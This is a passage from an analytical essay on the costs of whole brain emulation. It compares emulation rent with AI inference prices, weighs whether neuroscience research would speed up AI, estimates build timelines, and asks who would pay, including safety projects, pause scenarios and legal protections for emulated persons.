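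At the pace of the 2010s, memory prices would take 9 to 12 years to undo a 4.5-fold rise. They might fall much faster once manufacturers build more factories, since demand from AI data centres caused the shortage. But TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will take up 68% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, up from 47% in 2026. Higher memory prices also make AI models more expensive to run, but each model needs far less memory than an emulation.

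#### What an emulation might cost when it arrives

Today's prices may be a poor guide to the cost of an emulation that nobody can build for another 20 years. If chips kept improving by 49% a year until 2048, djbinder's rent of $40,000 an hour would fall to about $6, far below a professional's wage. If the rent instead fell as fast as memory prices have since 2010, it would be between $1,100 and $2,400 an hour. These are very long extrapolations, but the gap between them shows how much the rent depends on memory prices.

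In Sandberg's model, emulation could also be cheap from the start if neuroscience or scanning is the last thing to be ready. Computers would have kept improving in the meantime, so $1 million of hardware might run hundreds of emulations. In a quarter of these scenarios it could run billions, though Sandberg is unsure how plausible such extreme results are. If hardware is last, the first emulation uses all the computing power its makers can afford.

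Emulations might eventually become cheaper than people, at least at today's wages, but beating AI on cost would be much harder. Language models run on the same kinds of chip, so they would get most of the same savings even if nobody trained a better model after 2026. To catch up, emulation researchers would have to find large savings that AI developers couldn't copy.

### Would brain research help AI first?

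Bostrom and Shulman, among others, have raised the possibility that research toward emulation might produce better AI before anyone finishes an emulation. Scientists who understood how the brain learns, but couldn't yet copy a whole brain, could use the brain's learning methods in an ordinary AI system. Bostrom calls this neuromorphic AI and worries that it could be less safe than either an emulation or an AI designed from scratch.

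In 2026, the LessWrong writer TsviBT developed this into an argument against most emulation research. An emulation works only if it reproduces every important part of the brain, including slow chemical changes, rare cells and regions that are hard to reach. An AI developer could benefit from just one part of that work, such as an accurate model of how neurons learn. Someone could take a partial model of a mouse's cortex, make it much larger and train it to do useful tasks while emulation researchers were still working on the rest of the brain.

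Researchers would also be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning. TsviBT argues that this makes a model more capable much more easily than it makes the model more human. On this view, research that has solved between about 5% and 95% of the problem does harm, and the benefits come only near the end. A secret project could in theory keep its findings from others, but TsviBT thinks the work is too large and difficult for one isolated group.

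Steven Byrnes agrees that a project aiming at a full human emulation would create dangerous abilities along the way, but he disagrees about connectomes, which are maps of the brain's wiring. He thinks the cortex learns in a fairly uniform way throughout, and laboratories have already published thousands of studies of small pieces of it, so a map of the whole brain would reveal little more about how the cortex learns. It would reveal much more about the few thousand distinct groups of neurons behind innate drives. He estimates that researchers now characterise only about ten of these groups a year. Understanding the ones behind compassion might help people design safer AI.

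One commenter thinks the danger hardly matters, because AI companies are improving their models quickly without help from neuroscience. TsviBT replies that the plan to use emulations for safety assumes brains still have an important ability that AI lacks. Emulation research could give AI that ability, but if brains have no such ability, it is unclear what emulations would add.

#### How large the effect might be

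djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The calculation multiplies two numbers:

speed-up = neuroscience's share of AI progress × the project's share of relevant neuroscience

The central estimates are that neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress and that emulation projects account for 7% of the relevant neuroscience. Multiplied together, these give 0.21%, or 0.8 days for each year of AI progress. The full range is 0.2 to 4 days. Neuroscience's share is low because most recent advances, such as better optimisers and training data, did not come from studying the brain. Even if emulation projects accounted for all the relevant neuroscience, their contribution would be only 11 days a year.

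An average like this could miss a single important discovery. djbinder considers a 20% chance per decade of a breakthrough that saves AI developers five years, which would raise neuroscience's expected share to 10%. Even then, the project would speed up AI by only two or three days for each year of progress. But TsviBT's argument is about projects that get most of the way to an emulation, which would cost far more than $100 million and reveal far more about the brain. djbinder's figure is therefore good evidence that a modest grant would do little harm, but weaker evidence about a project large enough to succeed.

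AI would keep its cost advantage whether or not the brain uses unusually efficient methods. If it does, AI developers could adopt those methods without simulating the rest of the brain. If it doesn't, studying the brain won't make emulations much cheaper to run.

### Could advanced AI build emulations quickly?

AI that could do any scientist's desk work would remove many of the delays in Schons's forecast. It could trace neurons, design experiments and write the simulation software. djbinder thinks the physical work would then limit how fast the research could go.

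| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the update rules | 3–12 months | Laboratory-grown neurons take 1–3 months to mature, and researchers would need two to four batches |
| Testing the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Each correction means more scanning and testing, which takes weeks or months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue chemically takes several weeks |

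Researchers would have to do most of these steps in order, because they would learn little from testing a mouse emulation without the right rules, and because scanning destroys the human brain. Together the steps would take 7 to 20 months. djbinder puts the minimum at about six months, if everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment, but thinks the work could easily take more than a year. A careful team might also want to emulate a monkey before a person.

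Spending more could speed up the scan, but not the chemistry. djbinder's one-year scan needs 16,000 microscopes, so finishing in three months would take about 64,000, plus 4,000 to 8,000 people or an equivalent number of robots to process the tissue. Manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. But the instruments are fairly simple, and djbinder thinks a large factory could make enough if it could get the cameras, lasers and other parts.

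Checking an emulation's long-term behaviour would be harder to speed up. Suppose researchers wanted to know whether it still learned normally after a year. At five times real time, the test would take ten weeks. If they found a fault in the slow learning rules, they would have to correct it and start again, so five attempts would take a year.

A very capable AI might find shortcuts to whole brain emulation. It could develop better molecular simulations to replace most experiments on neurons, although djbinder expects researchers would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results. A scanner that worked on living people would remove the need to prepare tissue, but nobody knows of a signal that could carry enough detail out of a living brain without damaging it.

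Starting earlier would help only a little. djbinder estimates that everything the field learns before AGI would save half a month if AGI arrives in three years, and three months if it arrives in twenty. An extra $100 million would save only about a week, because advanced AI would quickly redo most of the earlier intellectual work.

If the emulation project took 12 to 20 months and the current trend in AI prices continued, the price of the AI abilities available at the start would fall by a factor of 13 to 70 before the emulation was ready.

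## Who would pay for an emulation that costs more than AI?

People who want to survive as emulations are the most likely buyers, because neither an AI model nor another person can do that for them. Scientists might pay for short experiments. AI safety projects that want copies of trusted researchers have less reason to pay, because the living researchers are much cheaper. djbinder thinks emulations could make AI safer mainly if governments paused AI development.

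### People who want to survive

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk in which Cannell gave survival and labour as the two main motives for emulation. Cheap AI weakens only the labour motive, because someone who believes that an emulation would really be them has no reason to accept a chatbot with their opinions instead.

In 1994, Hanson expected some people to accept uploading even if it destroyed their brains, and expected investors to pay for it because uploads would be productive workers "without A.I." If an emulation's wages can't cover its rent, the customer must be very rich. At $40,000 an hour, running one continuously costs about $350 million a year, which a person with $10 billion earning 5% a year could afford. Someone less rich could run for an hour a day, at about $15 million a year, if other customers used the chips the rest of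 the time. Running slowly all day would save nothing, because a slow emulation fills as much memory as a fast one.

These customers can also wait for prices to fall. Storing a scan costs about $840,000 a year, and a preserved brain needs no computer. Much of their money might therefore go to preservation and scanning long before anyone runs the emulation. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, told the 2023 workshop that scanning every synapse in a human brain could take a year and cost less than $100 million. That figure looks much too low, because djbinder's lowest estimates are around $1 billion.

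A customer who wants to survive as an emulation also needs the most faithful and expensive kind, because they would care if the copy had lost their childhood memories, which might not matter to an employer.

Eon, the company behind the walking virtual fly, gives a reason for emulation that doesn't depend on cheap labour. Its *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* promises an "engineering sprint" instead of a research programme lasting decades. Eon's existence shows that someone will fund the work, but not how many customers would pay for the result.

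### Medical and scientific research

Schons argues that an emulation would combine the realism of a biological brain with the ease of changing a computer model. A researcher could give an emulation a simulated drug, then restore it to its earlier state and repeat the same ten minutes without the drug, recording every neuron both times. Researchers can't do this with a living patient, or with a language model, which has no dopamine receptors for a drug to act on.

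Ten minutes of a human emulation would cost about $6,700, which a laboratory could afford. Many experiments wouldn't need a human brain, and a mouse brain model that fits on four to seven of the largest chips would cost $20 to $35 an hour. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes researchers starting with small animals and puts a human emulation a few decades away.

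Research budgets are too small to keep many human emulations running. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* cites a figure of $0.5 billion a year for basic neuroscience worldwide, though it notes $2–4 billion may be closer. A year's funding at the lower figure would pay to run one human emulation for about 17 months.

### Copies of trusted researchers

Safety projects want emulations for their judgement and human values. According to Foresight Institute, this strategy works only if there is enough time before advanced AI arrives, money can greatly speed up emulation research, and the faster research doesn't create new dangers.

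Davidad presented the best-known plan at the same workshop. He called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, "given unlimited funding". *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* explains that the aim is to run uploaded alignment researchers faster, so they have more time to think before dangerous AI arrives.

*Rethinking uploading given 10 year AI timelines* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposed using expansion microscopy and fluorescent antibodies to map the receptors at synapses. Researchers would experiment on slices of living human brain and on organoids, which are small, lab-grown clumps of human neurons. They would then train AI to use images of dead tissue to predict how neurons behave.

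The davidad dialogue mentions a total of about $500 billion over 15 years. Davidad's own calculation covers only the microscopes. An expanded human brain and spinal cord would fill 1.9 cubic metres, and one microscope images about 10^-14 cubic metres a second. To finish in ten years, or 3 × 10^8 seconds, the project would need:

1.9 ÷ (10^-14 × 3 × 10^8) ≈ 600,000 microscopes

Buying 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each would cost $120 billion. The work would take six million microscope-years, compared with 16,000 in djbinder's optimistic estimate, which assumes much faster microscopes.

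Scanning with X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, could be far cheaper. Davidad estimates that 300 beamlines at $10 million each could scan the brain in ten years for $3 billion, if engineers made the method about ten times faster. But X-rays can't distinguish many kinds of protein, so this would work only if researchers can infer a synapse's receptors from its shape.

When asked how he would start with $1 billion, davidad listed teams that would work on protein labelling, organoids, a dedicated beamline and robotic microscope factories, and finish emulating the worm *C. elegans*. The workshop awarded grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. Davidad has since stopped pursuing the plan.

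It is also unclear whether faster researchers would make AI safe. One commenter on the dialogue predicts that today's alignment researchers, given a hundred years, would settle on a plausible idea that didn't work. Another thinks they would find a solution if one exists. A third notes that people already have a safe option, not building dangerous AI, and aren't taking it, so they might ignore advice from uploads too.

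#### What 100 copies would cost

djbinder objects that emulations would be too expensive, too few and too slow to add much to human research. Running 100 emulated researchers without a break would cost:

100 × $40,000 × 8,760 hours ≈ $35 billion a year

djbinder puts worldwide spending on AI research and development at $100–200 billion a year, so the 100 researchers would cost 18% to 35% of it. They would also need two million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the forecast world supply for the end of 2026. With 1% of the supply, operators could run 20 emulations at the end of 2026 and 50 a year later.

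Running at five times real time, 100 emulations that never rested would do as much work in a year as 2,190 people. Hiring those people at $200 an hour would cost about $880 million, a fortieth of what the emulations would cost. The main attraction of copying is that a project may not be able to find 2,190 people as good as its best researcher. But each hour of a copy's work would have to be worth 40 times as much as an hour from the people the project could hire.

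A project could use fewer emulations if it needed them to study human values rather than to work as researchers. In a talk, Cannell described costly uploads as an up-front investment in making AI behave well, after which AI would do the work. djbinder doubts this would be necessary, because language models have already learned a lot about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains.

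### If governments paused AI development

Emulations would probably arrive at least a year after advanced AI, and djbinder expects AI to be far ahead of them by then. A worldwide pause in AI development would give researchers time to finish an emulation and its copies time to do useful work before more powerful AI arrived.

djbinder estimates how much a $100 million investment made now would reduce existential risk, the risk of a disaster that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. The estimate multiplies four inputs:

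- a 10% chance that copies of trusted people would improve safety in a way that nothing cheaper could
- a 10% chance of a pause, if so
- a 0.3% chance that the investment makes the difference between emulations arriving before the pause collapses and arriving too late
- a 10-percentage-point reduction in existential risk if they arrive in time.

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 3 × 10^-6

The investment would therefore have about three chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe.

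The 0.3% is so low because $100 million would bring emulations forward by only about 0.3 months. That helps only if the pause would have collapsed during those nine days. If building an emulation takes 12 months and the pause has a chance *h* of collapsing each month, the probability is roughly:

0.3 × *h* × e^(−12*h*)

The investment would make no difference if the pause were very stable, because it would last long enough anyway, or very unstable, because it would still collapse too early. The probability peaks at 0.9%, when *h* is 1/12 and the pause lasts 12 months on average. djbinder uses 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be so favourable.

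The table changes these inputs.

| Change to djbinder's inputs | Chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| The timing is as favourable as possible (0.9%) | 9 |
| Emulations have a 50% chance of being useful | 15 |
| The investment saves three months instead of 0.3 | About 30 |
| Usefulness and a pause each have a 50% chance | 75 |
| Usefulness and a pause are both certain | 300 |
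| The investment guarantees that emulations arrive in time | 1,000 |

The result is low mainly because the time saving is small. The two 10% figures are guesses and could easily be wrong, but even raising both to 100% would increase the result less than guaranteeing that emulations arrived in time.

Smaller grants save more time per dollar. djbinder estimates that $10 million would save half as much time as $100 million, while $1 billion would save only 0.5 months. On these figures, a $10 million grant might be worthwhile, but a $1 billion grant almost certainly wouldn't be. The calculation leaves out the risk of speeding up AI, which is the main objection in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*.

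A government that had already paused AI would be comparing emulations with living researchers, who could also work during the pause. Suppose the pause lasted three years and building the emulations took the first year. Running at five times human speed, each copy would have ten subjective years to work in the remaining two, compared with three years for a living researcher. The extra time could help with a problem in which each step depends on the last, if the copies could still learn. In a pause of several decades, living researchers would have time to do the work themselves.

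### What legal protection would cost

An emulation of a person might itself be a person, with a claim to be paid, to refuse work and not to be deleted. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) explores this through a story set in 2080, long after governments have banned AI beyond a certain level. The ban allows emulation, so a company called OpenMind combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers into one emulation, Emma, then tests and edits her until she is safe and useful.

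Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which OpenMind wrongs Emma, including deleting copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her about whether she is being tested, confining her and making her work without pay. They think it would be reasonable to put the probability that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more. Even a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as a person's would require OpenMind to justify how it treats her.

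The table shows what some protections would cost at current prices. The AI column uses the earlier estimate of $110 per human-equivalent hour for difficult research, and the storage needed for DeepSeek-V3.

| Protection | Emulation | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 an hour | $110 an hour |
| Pay of $200 per hour of work | $40,200 an hour | $310 an hour |
| Eight hours' work a day, running all day | $120,000 per hour worked | No obvious equivalent |
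| No deletion | $840,000 a year to store each copy | About $170 a year to store the model |

Fair pay would hardly change the price of an emulation today. But if the rent fell to $6 an hour, a wage of $200 an hour would be nearly the whole cost, and the emulation would be no cheaper than a living person. Bradley and Saad expect companies to resist paying emulations fairly because the point of using them is cheap labour. They also doubt that any pay could be fair if the emulation couldn't look for another job or spend the money freely.

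A ban on deletion would matter more. A copy that works for eight hours costs $320,000 in rent, but storing it forever would take a fund of about $17 million, assuming 5% interest and constant storage prices. Operators could no longer afford to start a fresh copy for every task. If the law required them to keep each copy running, every new copy would add $350 million to their annual costs.

The cost of respecting an emulation's consent is harder to estimate. Emma can't agree in advance to the process that creates her, and OpenMind can't inform her fully without spoiling its safety tests. A copy of one volunteer would avoid part of this problem, because the volunteer could agree before the scan. But the copy might later change its mind, and if the law let it resign, the operator could lose a researcher after spending billions on the scan.

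Bradley and Saad argue that near-term AI systems with plausible signs of consciousness would raise the same ten problems. Paying both kinds of system $200 an hour would lower the ratio of the emulation's cost to the AI model's from about 360 to about 130. A ban on deletion would cost AI companies far less than it would cost emulation operators. AI developers could also try to leave out the features that might give their systems moral interests, but the makers of a faithful emulation couldn't, because they would be copying a person who has those interests. The philosopher Robert Long presented emulations at the 2023 workshop as an easy case for AI welfare because they are so similar to people.

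High costs would also protect emulations from some kinds of mistreatment. Emma spends about ten million subjective years in one stage of testing, which would cost $3.5 quadrillion at $350 million a year. Mistreatment on that scale would be possible only if emulations became very cheap to run.

People who want to survive as emulations might find legal personhood worth paying for. An emulation that could own property could pay for its own computing rather than depend on its heirs to keep the computer running.
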